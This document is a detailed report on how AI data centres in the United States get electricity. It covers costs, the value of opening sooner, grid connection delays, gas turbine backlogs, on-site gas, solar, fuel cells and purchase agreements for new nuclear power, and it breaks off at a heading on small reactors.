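In Epoch AI's model, a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The IT equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and cooling and other overhead add 14% to its electricity use, so the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the electricity costs $590 million, or 7% of the total.

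Electricity's share of the total cost depends on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the total rises to about $13 billion and electricity falls below 5% of it, while at seven years the total is $7 billion and electricity's share is a little over 8%. Either way, doubling the price of electricity would add less than a tenth to the total.

theCUBE Research objects that this comparison is misleading, because electricity is the largest running cost once a company has paid for its chips. It cites estimates that electricity makes up between 30% and 85% of a site's cash operating costs, depending on local prices and how heavily the site is used. That is a good reason to negotiate a cheaper contract. But an owner deciding whether to keep the chips running would compare the electricity with what the chips can earn. An hour's use of an H100 chip rents for about $2.40 and takes at most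 1.3 kWh, including cooling. Electricity would have to cost about $1.80 per kWh, more than 20 times Epoch AI's price, before switching off saved money.

### The cost of a year's delay

In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of powering the same AI data centre in 4,317 places across the continental United States. The data centre has 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW, and its power supply covers its full needs in at least 99% of hours.

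The owner can wait for a grid connection and pay the local industrial price, build an off-grid gas plant with diesel generators as backup, or build an off-grid solar farm with batteries. The solar farm can use alternating current (AC), as the grid does, or direct current (DC). Solar panels and batteries supply DC and chips run on it, so a DC site needs no inverters to convert the current and wastes less energy. DC wiring made solar power 18% cheaper on average.

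In the model, a solar farm takes two years and a grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region. A gas plant takes four years, because the turbines take three years to arrive and 30% of the construction can't start until then.

Energy planners usually compare power sources by their *levelised cost*, which is the lifetime cost divided by the lifetime energy, with later years counting for less. On this measure the grid is usually cheapest. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents per kWh, and power from a DC solar farm in the Permian Basin of west Texas costs 27 cents. Off-grid solar is expensive because the site has to get through the longest cloudy spell of the year. One design for southern California has almost seven times as much solar capacity as the data centre's peak demand. For two places with equal yearly sunshine, the cost was 21 cents in Colorado and 61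 cents in foggy northern California.

Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting:

*speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(Cₜ + Oₜ + Vₜ) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [Eₜ ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]*

For each year *t*, *C* is construction spending, *O* is running costs and *E* is the energy delivered. The discount rate *r* is 7%. *V* is the value of the lost compute, which equals the number of chips times the hours they cannot run times the rental price of $2.40 an hour.

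| Way to power the site | Time to build | Cheapest in, if gas takes four years | Cheapest in, if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | Almost none | Almost none |
| Off-grid gas with diesel backup | 3 or 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

Gas compares poorly with the grid at four years because places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid power too. The grid is the better option in places such as east Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years.

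If 100,000 chips sit idle for a year, the lost rent is 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion. The 131 MW site would use at most 1.15 TWh of electricity in a year, which costs $115 million at 10 cents per kWh. A one-year delay therefore costs about as much as 18 years of electricity for the site.

By these figures, if the site runs for 25 years and the owner discounts future money at 7% a year, opening a year earlier is worth roughly 15 cents for every kWh the site ever uses. The owner could pay nearly three times Epoch AI's price and still be better off than if it waited the extra year.

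For this site, 25 years of solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour has a discounted cost of at most $3.7 billion, while two years of lost compute cost $3.9 billion. Even free electricity would therefore be a worse deal if it arrived two years later, and an inventor with a cheaper but slower source of power would struggle to win this customer on price. Suppliers that can deliver power soon have much more to gain, which is why xAI and others have paid for gas turbines beside their data centres.

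### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends most on the $2.40 rental price. Newkirk and colleagues argue that an hour of chip time is worth at least that much to the company that owns the chip, because otherwise the company should rent the chip out. A developer racing to train a better model than its rivals may value the time much more.

But the $2.40 is revenue, and a developer that learns early about a delay can often put off most of its costs by buying its chips later. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, for H100 servers, had a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt, or roughly $1.30 per chip-hour. If the developer avoids all of that cost during the delay, it loses only about $1.10 per chip-hour, and the price it should pay for opening a year earlier falls from 15 cents per kWh to about 7. Newkirk and colleagues found that DC solar is a better choice than the grid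 at the median location only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61. At $1.10, the grid would be the better choice in most places.

The high figure applies to a company that already has chips in its warehouse, a situation Microsoft's chief executive feared in 2025, and the low one applies to a company that can still change its chip order. Even an extra 7 cents would nearly double the price of power, so AI companies still have reason to pay more to get it sooner, but the case for building off-grid solar farms across the country is weaker.

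The two-year solar build is plausible but untested at this scale. An expert whom Newkirk and colleagues consulted put the average for a large solar and battery project at 18 months, with a range of 16 to 24. Another said battery suppliers would need 18 to 36 months to set up new production if, for example, a country restricted exports. The model also assumes developers can get land without delay. The Californian design, which serves 50,000 chips, would need about 1,900 acres. At the same ratio, a site with a 1 GW peak, about the size of the largest today, would cover more than 28,000 acres, or 115 square kilometres. DC equipment is another risk, because some safety devices are not yet on sale and nobody has shown how a complete system performs above 100 MW.

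Other simplifications in the model favour the grid or gas. It leaves out the cost of the new substations and lines that a large grid customer may need, and it assumes a three-year wait for turbines, the shortest that manufacturers reported, though some buyers face four to seven years. But it disfavours gas by leaving out rented turbines, which xAI used to open a site in months. The model bases its grid waiting times on those of power plants, because no systematic data exist for large customers.

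Under many of these assumptions, raising a site's uptime from 99% to 99.9% should cost more than it is worth. Going from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing, but going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about a tenth as much, and the extra panels and batteries cost more than that everywhere. A company that mainly wants to train models could therefore accept a less reliable supply than data centres traditionally require, if it came sooner.

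### Have energy companies noticed?

AI companies' willingness to pay for power speeds up energy supply only if it benefits the firms that build power plants and equipment. Share prices are one indicator, since a company with valuable shares can raise money more cheaply for factories and research. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* examines energy companies' shares before and after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

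Between December 2022 and January 2026, the S&P 500 rose by more than 70%. Utilities in American data-centre hotspots gained only about 38% in market value, and other American utilities gained 17%. Makers of gas turbines and grid equipment, fuel-cell and geothermal companies, and American nuclear companies did much better, and some of these groups gained more in percentage terms than AI companies.

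A share price can rise for many reasons, so the IEA also measured how closely each group's daily share prices followed those of AI companies. It compared 2018 to November 2022 with the period since, adjusting for movements in the wider market and changes in American energy policy. The link strengthened most for American nuclear companies and makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment, and the IEA also sees a stronger link for some energy start-ups. It found no statistically significant change for most of the sector, including utilities.

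Data centres are too small a customer to lift the whole energy sector. The IEA expects them to require $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion of energy investment by 2030, out of about $18 trillion for the sector. The share-price gains went largely to companies selling equipment that is in short supply, as one would expect if buyers care most about speed. But the study measures what investors believe, and the same pattern would appear if investors simply bought any share connected to AI. Turbine and grid equipment makers also benefit from growing electricity demand unrelated to AI.

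The companies' own plans are more solid evidence, and the largest manufacturers are cautious. Siemens Energy intends to raise its yearly turbine output from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028 to 2030, and GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, both in their existing factories. Smaller manufacturers have bolder plans. Caterpillar plans to increase turbine production by 250% by 2030, and Boom Supersonic, a start-up founded to build airliners, aims to produce 2 GW a year by 2028. These plans mostly expand production of existing designs, though Boom's adaptation of its engine for a new market is a modest form of innovation.

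### The price rise in the mid-Atlantic

Higher electricity prices would give every power company a reason to build, including those that never deal with an AI developer. Prices have risen most clearly on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 states across the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and includes the world's densest cluster of data centres, in Virginia. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of PJM's markets, reported that wholesale power cost $136.53 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the first quarter of 2026, up 76% from $77.78 a year earlier. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the rise to "rampant demand from data centers".

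The breakdown supports a more limited claim. The price of the electricity itself accounted for $43 of the $59 increase, and that price also depends on fuel prices and the weather. Another $14, or about a quarter, came from the *capacity market*, in which PJM pays power plants to be available in future years. Ostrovsky reports that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the total rise, about the same as the capacity market's share. This estimate would be too high if it counts the whole capacity increase, because Monitoring Analytics says that data centres did not cause all of it. It would be too low if data centres also raised the price of the electricity itself.

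The monitor later estimated that, in the first seven months of 2026, existing and expected data centres accounted for $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the wholesale price, through the capacity market alone (Utility Dive, 2026). Over PJM's last four capacity auctions, they added $29.4 billion to what customers pay.

Much of that cost comes from data centres that PJM expects but that have not been built yet. The auctions depend on forecasts of peak demand, which the IEA notes may include duplicate requests from developers. A PJM rule change also gave some gas plants less credit for being available, which reduced supply on paper. Critics of PJM's forecasts point to Texas, where data centres have also grown quickly but prices have risen only about as much as the national average. Forecasts matter less in Texas because it has no capacity market, but the state has also been adding solar, wind and batteries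 rapidly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from market design and how much from added supply.

In March 2026, traders expected Texan wholesale electricity prices to stay roughly flat until 2030, which suggests they thought that supply would keep up or that many planned data centres would never open. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2026) models what would happen if all 371 announced Texan projects, totalling 38.9 GW, opened by 2030. In its main case, household electricity costs in summer rise by 1.64 cents per kWh. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase falls to 0.92 cents when developers can build gas plants next to the data centres, so limits on where plants can be built can also raise prices.

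### Why earlier data centres may have lowered bills

Data centres may have lowered household electricity prices for most of the past decade. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160%, which implies that data centres cut prices by about 6%.

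Much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and lines that cost the same however much people use them, so when a grid has room to spare, a new customer shares those costs and the average price falls. It is hard to prove that data centres have this effect, because they may simply choose states where power is cheap. To address this, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways that the government planned in each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres went. They argue that the highway plans have no other connection to electricity prices once population and income are taken into account. But the plans predict data centre locations fairly weakly, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the highways could still have affected prices by attracting other industries.

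The data end in 2024, before PJM's prices jumped, and Watten and colleagues warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Data centres used spare capacity at first, which gave power companies little reason to build, and prices began to rise only where that capacity ran short.

How much further prices rise depends on new construction. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a model by Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang of 113 GW of planned American data centres in 2035. If nobody built any new plants, wholesale prices would rise 20 to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, and generators across the country would earn about $60 billion a year in extra profit. That profit would be a large incentive to build, but the expected cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant is 65% higher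 than in projections made before 2022, so part of the price increase would only cover higher costs.

### Why the market price understates what AI companies would pay

The market price of electricity is a poor guide to what AI companies would pay. Data centres' measured effect on the price in PJM is about 1 cent per kWh, while a developer might rationally pay 7 to 15 cents per kWh to open a year earlier. Everyone in a region pays the market price, so a rise to a level only AI companies could afford would hurt households, and anger over bills is already a political problem. Capacity prices in PJM's two most recent auctions hit a legal maximum, which protects customers but also limits what companies can earn by building new plants.

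AI companies therefore pay for speed mostly through private contracts, such as deposits on turbines or long-term purchases from a particular plant. Regulators and utilities are beginning to require similar commitments for grid service. The IEA reports that 24 American states have approved or proposed rules requiring commitments such as financial guarantees or minimum payments for up to 20 years. From January 2027, Virginia will apply minimum charges and exit fees to large customers that use power steadily. A utility with such a guarantee can build a plant or a line with less fear of repeating 2002, even if the market price stays low.

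## What delays new power today, and which routes around the delays work?

AI companies will pay well above the market price for electricity that arrives early, but money shortens some delays more than others. A utility can't sell space on a transmission line that hasn't been built. A turbine factory that has sold its output for years ahead can supply one customer sooner only by making another wait longer. Most data centres still get their power through the grid, and the alternatives skip some of the steps this involves.

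### From a request to a live connection

A developer first asks the grid operator to study its project. The operator models the grid at peak demand with the new power plant or data centre added, looks for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. According to Works in Progress, the developer can then withdraw or pay for a further study of the physical connection. If it also accepts the price of the connection, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building.

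Power plants that signed an agreement in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months since their first request. The median wait for the whole process had reached 55 months by 2023. The two figures cover different plants, but comparing them suggests that studies and negotiation take up more than half the time.

Withdrawals slow the studies. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may disappear from the plan, and the operator may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a new study raised a 242 MW wind farm's share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, partly because many were speculative or duplicates. A longer queue gives developers more reason to file extra requests. Operators now study projects in groups and ask for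 larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

Construction then adds its own delays. In 2025 the IEA estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries. Transformers, which change the voltage between the line and the site, are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Siemens Energy's grid equipment division took orders worth 1.48 times its sales in the quarter to June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog* (2026). The division's backlog of €51 billion equals about three and a half years of sales at that quarter's pace.

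A new gas plant also needs a turbine and an air pollution permit. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the lead time for new turbines at five to seven years, while Siemens Energy quotes about three. American law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major permit, and the developer can't start building until they approve it.

| Step | Typical wait | What the figure covers |
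|---|---|---|
| Grid studies and agreement | 34 months | Power plants that signed in 2023 |
| Whole connection process | 55 months | Median power plant in 2023 |
| New transmission line | 4 to 8 years | Rich countries |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years | United States, mid-2025 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 7 years | New orders in 2026 |
| Air permit for a large gas plant | Up to 1 year | Legal limit for a decision |

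Some of these waits overlap, since a developer can order a transformer while the studies are under way. But doing so risks millions of dollars on a connection the developer may not get.

### Spare power and full lines

Connections can be scarcer than power plants because a grid built for peak demand has spare power the rest of the time. In Texas in 2024, 42% of capacity went unused half of the time, according to Works in Progress. A data centre may be unable to use that spare power because the operator studies only the peak, when the lines between the plants and the data centre fill up. By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 GW in Texas, where total demand had never exceeded 85.9 GW.

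Data centres also reserve grid capacity that they may not use for years. The IEA notes that owners fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. The grid operator has to keep the unused capacity free in the meantime.

The argument is weaker for PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, which also seems to be short of power plants. PJM raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, but its capacity auction for that year, held in July 2026, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, according to Crosier and colleagues. Slow connections are partly to blame for the shortage. By 2025, many gigawatts of renewable projects had been in PJM's connection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that the 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of them had been connected.

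Crosier and colleagues offer another reason why high prices may not bring enough new plants. A plant takes years to build, the owner can't undo the investment, and nobody knows how many planned data centres will open. Each new plant also lowers the market price, which reduces income from the owner's existing plants. In their model, it can be best for an owner to stop building plants while demand is still growing. Newcomers have no income from existing plants to protect, so a queue that keeps them out makes this problem worse. The model is highly simplified, but in it, with Texan figures, data centre demand growing by 6 GW a year and no new supply, wholesale prices double in ten years.

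### New rules for large customers

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate for data centres, and ordered the operators to justify or change them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the decision stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

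Agreeing on new rules for connecting large customers has been hard. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales to final customers and FERC regulates the transmission system, so it is unclear who has authority over a data centre that connects directly to a large transmission line.

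In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study could show where a new plant and a new data centre would offset each other's effect on the lines. If PJM met the deadline, the studies would take about a third of the 34 months that power plants have typically waited for an agreement. The utility would still have to build the upgrades, so a customer that needs a new line would gain much less.

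Other operators' proposals include rules on flexible demand and on *bring-your-own-capacity*, under which a data centre supplies or pays for new generation to cover its needs. This protects other customers from shortages, but the developer may end up waiting for turbines instead of a grid connection.

Texas's grid operator lets new power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished, as long as they reduce their output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy, known as *connect and manage*, for much of the speed of the Texan queue, the fastest in the country. Other American grids offer something similar, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower, guaranteed service, because plants without it can't earn capacity payments.

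This kind of deal may suit data centres better because they don't depend on capacity payments. FERC has approved a service without guaranteed supply for large customers of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. In Savalia (2026), *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, an electrical engineer argues that customers ready to cut their use when the grid is strained will get power first.

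### The order books for gas turbines

Developers that don't want to wait for the grid mostly turn to gas, and so do many of the utilities that would otherwise supply them. Three companies dominate the market for large turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of that, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule until the customer places an order.

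The total had more than doubled in a year, from 55 GW in mid-2025. GE Vernova reported 62 GW that September, and the total reached 83 GW by December. In the second quarter of 2026, the company signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW.

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog has climbed to 116 GW. The company expected to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the backlog would take almost six years to clear. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rose steadily between those dates, it would clear the backlog around the start of 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By September, new turbine orders faced delivery in 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb,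 2026).

| Company | Gas turbines on order, mid-2026 | Recent pace | Announced expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including 63 GW of reservations | 3 GW shipped in the second quarter | 30 GW a year in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 6 GW shipped in the same quarter | 30 GW a year by 2028 to 2030 |
| Mitsubishi | 32 GW | Backlog up from 23 GW in 2025 | Double its 2024 capacity |

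The Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi figures come from Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Siemens Energy expected its orders and customer reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026), and its production slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

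Siemens Energy executives said in November that high demand for gas turbines could last through 2035 and that the American midterm elections were unlikely to slow orders from data centres (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Manufacturers have an interest in predicting high demand. The company's total backlog, which includes grid equipment and wind turbines, rose only from €162 billion in June to €164 billion at the end of September. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that growth has also eased at GE Vernova.

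A slowdown in new orders would not help anyone who wants a turbine before 2030, because manufacturers have already sold most of those slots. Some could open up if customers gave up their reservations, since GE Vernova's firm orders alone would fill its factories only until about the end of 2028.

### How quickly have manufacturers responded?

Turbine makers have responded to demand by expanding production. GE Vernova had raised production several times in the 16 months before January 2026 and was still sold out through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). By the middle of 2026 it had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine factories, and it expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Since 2025, Siemens Energy has added capacity to make about 30 more medium-sized turbines and plans to add capacity for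 another 15.

Gas turbine output is growing far more slowly than orders. GE Vernova's contracts grew by 111% in one year, but it plans to raise production by 50% over four years. Siemens Energy expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 financial year, no more than the 17 GW it reported for 2024. Its two figures may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that most of the extra supply is still to come.

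Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year. Factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year now, and a 30% expansion would raise that to between 78 and 91 GW by 2030. Unless manufacturers expand further, some buyers will go without.

The manufacturers have enough money to expand faster. In October, GE Vernova raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast to between $16 billion and $17 billion and doubled the amount it may spend on share buybacks to $20 billion (Phillips 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). It also agreed to buy Trench, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment, for $9 billion, which adds to its own factories but not to the world's total. The manufacturers' caution about expanding is understandable after the bust of 2002. An analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW will depend on turning more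 of its contracts into firm orders.

Raising output by half in four years is fairly quick for a heavy industry but slow compared with the power needs of AI, which have doubled every year. AI companies have coped partly by outbidding other buyers. S&P Global reports that customers pay extra for early delivery, especially for data centres, and currently care more about speed than efficiency. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that so much capacity had gone to data centres and the United States that buyers with other uses for turbines had put off their decisions.

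The AI industry can therefore get new turbines faster than total production grows, as long as other buyers are willing to wait. This can't go on indefinitely, because if gas plants supplied all of the 28 GW of new capacity that American AI would need each year on the recent trend, they would take more than 40% of the world's current turbine output.

Shortages also attract other suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Like Caterpillar's expansion, this increases the supply of an established type of machine.

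### How xAI opened a data centre in 122 days

xAI's site in Memphis shows what a company can do when it skips nearly every step. It moved into an empty factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Instead of waiting for new lines, it rented mobile gas turbines that already existed, which also avoided the factory queue.

xAI also skipped the air permit. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site in aerial photographs, though the company had no permit for them. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run without a permit for up to a year. Residents of nearby neighbourhoods, which already had a refinery and a gas power plant, objected strongly. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

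The turbines were meant to power the site until the utility finished upgrading the lines. The site would then switch to grid power and keep its generators for emergencies. Using on-site power this way lets a company start computing before it connects to the grid, which is very valuable when a year's delay can cost billions of dollars.

Few companies could repeat the whole method. Empty factories close to gas pipelines are rare, rental companies own a limited number of turbines, and the dispute in Memphis has made regulators and residents elsewhere more alert. A 1 GW site would need several times as many turbines, and its developer would find it much harder to treat them as temporary.

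### Permanent gas plants at data centres

Some developers plan to generate their own power for years. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) reports 47 GW of on-site gas projects at American data centres, either proposed or under active development. The IEA's satellite tracking found that about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. If those projects are of typical size, about 9 GW is under way.

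The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be 14 to 25% of the 108 GW that American AI data centres would need at the end of 2029 if the recent trend continues. It is enough to power several of the largest training runs, but the grid would have to supply most of the rest.

The IEA estimates that developers of on-site plants must build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW site has to keep running with two turbines out of service. With 333 MW turbines, it needs three to carry the load and two spares, or 1.67 GW in all. With 150 MW turbines, it needs seven and two spares, or 1.35 GW. A grid needs a smaller margin because thousands of customers share the same spare plants. Data centres that build their own plants therefore use more of the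 scarce turbines than utilities would need to serve them.

AI computing is also a difficult load for a gas plant to serve. In a training run, thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, and the IEA reports swings in power use of more than half of the servers' rated power within a second. Turbines can't follow changes that fast, so the site needs batteries to absorb them. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

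The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for large numbers of data centres, because it depends on the same turbines that everyone else is waiting for. An on-site plant also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity, and transformers and switchgear from the same backed-up factories that supply the grid. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, but the IEA says that most still prefer the grid, which is cheaper on average and more reliable.

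### Smaller turbines, steam boilers and fuel cells

Developers who can't get a large turbine can generate electricity from gas in several other ways. *Aeroderivative* turbines are adapted from jet engines and usually produce 30 to 60 MW each. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's customers ordered 61 of them and 52 heavy-duty turbines, though the 61 would together produce only about 2 to 4 GW. A site that uses many small machines needs fewer spares and can open in stages. But small turbines running alone burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant, and their manufacturers have backlogs too.

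Used turbines are available sooner than new ones. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from retired airliners as 48 MW generators, and some developers have bought turbines from closed power plants. These sources can help individual projects, but they depend on how many old engines and plants are available, and more orders can't increase the number of airliners already retired.

Some data centre developers are buying packaged boilers, which factories build whole and ship to the site, and pairing them with steam turbines, according to Robb. Burning gas in the boiler makes steam, which drives the turbine. This avoids the part of a gas turbine that is hardest to make, the blades that sit in the stream of burning gas, but it uses more fuel. A simple steam plant turns about a third of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with around 60% for the best combined-cycle plants.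 With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel costs about 4.1 cents per kWh instead of 2.3. The difference of nearly 2 cents is far less than the 7 to 15 cents per kWh that opening a year earlier can be worth.

*Fuel cells* make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. They emit very little of the smog-forming pollution that caused trouble in Memphis, so permits are easier to get. They also come in small units that a factory can build in months. In the 1980s, utilities' interest in small power sources that could be built quickly led to a burst of fuel-cell patents but no large industry. Data centres may now provide the market that fuel cells lacked then.

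The supply of fuel cells is still small. Bloom Energy, a leading American manufacturer, said in 2025 that it would double its yearly capacity to 2 GW by the end of 2026, which would be about 3% of what the world's gas turbine factories can make. The cells also need replacing after several years. But Bloom can add production lines much faster than a turbine maker can, so supply could grow quickly if data centres kept ordering fuel cells.

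### Solar panels and batteries

Off-grid solar farms with batteries avoid the turbine queue, the gas pipeline and the air permit. This is the only one of these routes whose main equipment is plentiful, because manufacturers have more solar panels than they can sell. Newkirk and colleagues found that a solar farm was often the cheapest way to power a data centre if the owner valued an earlier opening highly enough.

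Nobody has yet built one for a large AI data centre. A 1 GW site would need roughly 115 square kilometres, which is hard to find near a city, and American developers mostly build near cities. Kauf counts 21 large AI sites under construction in the US, and only two of them are more than 65 km from a city of 100,000 people or more.

A developer could start by adding solar panels to a gas-powered site. The panels would supply power during the day, and in poor weather the site would burn more gas instead of shutting down. This would cut the fuel bill and the pollution, but the site would need just as many gas generators, because it would rely on all of them on a cloudy evening. To avoid buying turbines, a developer has to build the much larger solar and battery system or accept that its chips will sometimes stand idle.

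### Old machines in new places

Most of this response uses machines that engineers have understood for decades. Charles Parsons built the first steam turbine generator in 1884, and a Swiss town was generating power with a gas turbine by 1940. Developers are now putting power plants next to data centres instead of on the grid, using aircraft engines on the ground, and buying turbines that would otherwise have gone to utilities and factories.

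Such changes can add power within a few years, which no new kind of power plant could do. They also give manufacturers little reason to improve their machines. A customer who cares more about getting power quickly than about efficiency will accept a ten-year-old design, and a manufacturer that has sold out until 2031 loses few sales by offering one.

The clearest signs of new technology are in the equipment that moves electricity around the site. GE Vernova is developing prototypes of *solid-state transformers* with large data centre companies, which share the research costs. These transformers use electronic switches to do the work of an ordinary transformer's heavy iron core and copper windings. GE Vernova expects the first orders as soon as 2027. It now earns about $300 million for each gigawatt of data centre capacity it serves, and its chief executive thinks new grid products could double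 or triple that.

AI demand is inducing some innovation quickly. Data centre companies are paying for it because denser racks of chips need power in a form that older equipment supplies less well. Solid-state transformers could relieve the shortage of ordinary ones if manufacturers can make them in large numbers, but they generate no electricity, so a site that uses them will still need a grid connection or its own power plant.

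## Can AI demand bring new nuclear, geothermal and storage technology in time?

AI companies are also signing contracts for power from technologies that nobody yet sells in quantity. Few of these are likely to supply a gigawatt before 2030. The dates in the table assume that current projects stay roughly on schedule.

| Technology | Running in late 2026 | Earliest credible gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
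| Restarted and upgraded old reactors | No restarted reactor supplying power yet | End of 2027 |
| Enhanced geothermal | One 33 MW commercial unit and a pilot | About 2030 |
| Batteries that last for days | Pilot projects | About 2030 |
| Small reactors in the United States | None | 2032 or 2033 |
| Solar-powered computing in orbit | Test satellites | Mid-2030s or later |
| Fusion | None | Late 2030s |

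### What a purchase agreement does for a developer

In a *power purchase agreement*, a customer promises to buy a plant's electricity at a set price, often for 15 to 20 years. Investors in a new technology worry that the plant won't work, that it will cost too much and that nobody will buy its power. The agreement removes the worry about finding a buyer, so investors should accept a lower return.

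Suppose a plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt, runs 90% of the time and repays its investors over 30 years. If they want a 12% annual return, repaying them adds 12.6 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If they accept 7%, it adds 8.2 cents. A contract that persuaded investors to accept the lower return would cut this part of the price by roughly a third without any change to the plant.

The developer still bears the risk of failure, because the customer usually pays only for the electricity it receives. A fixed price can even make a cost overrun worse for the developer, who can't pass it on to the customer.

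A conditional agreement helps a developer less, because it might take effect only if the developer gets a licence, finishes by a certain date and keeps the price below a limit. Banks can't count on the income until the developer has met these conditions, and by then the developer has already spent heavily on design and licensing. The agreement still gives the customer a cheap option on future power and the developer evidence of interest, which may help it sell shares.

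Amazon has both invested in the reactor company X-energy and secured a right to buy power from a planned plant in Washington state. The right covers the plant's first 320 MW, and nobody has yet applied for a permit for the plant (Voltgrid News, *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR*, 2026). But X-energy has also received a $500 million investment (Udinmwen, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, 2026), which can pay for engineering now.

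Technology companies are well suited to buying new energy technology first because they can take risks that a regulated utility would have to justify to its customers. *Utilities eye small modular nuclear reactors for reliability as hyperscalers drive demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that technology companies and the military are emerging as the earliest buyers of advanced reactors, while utilities are still working out where to put them and how to recover the cost.

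### Small reactors

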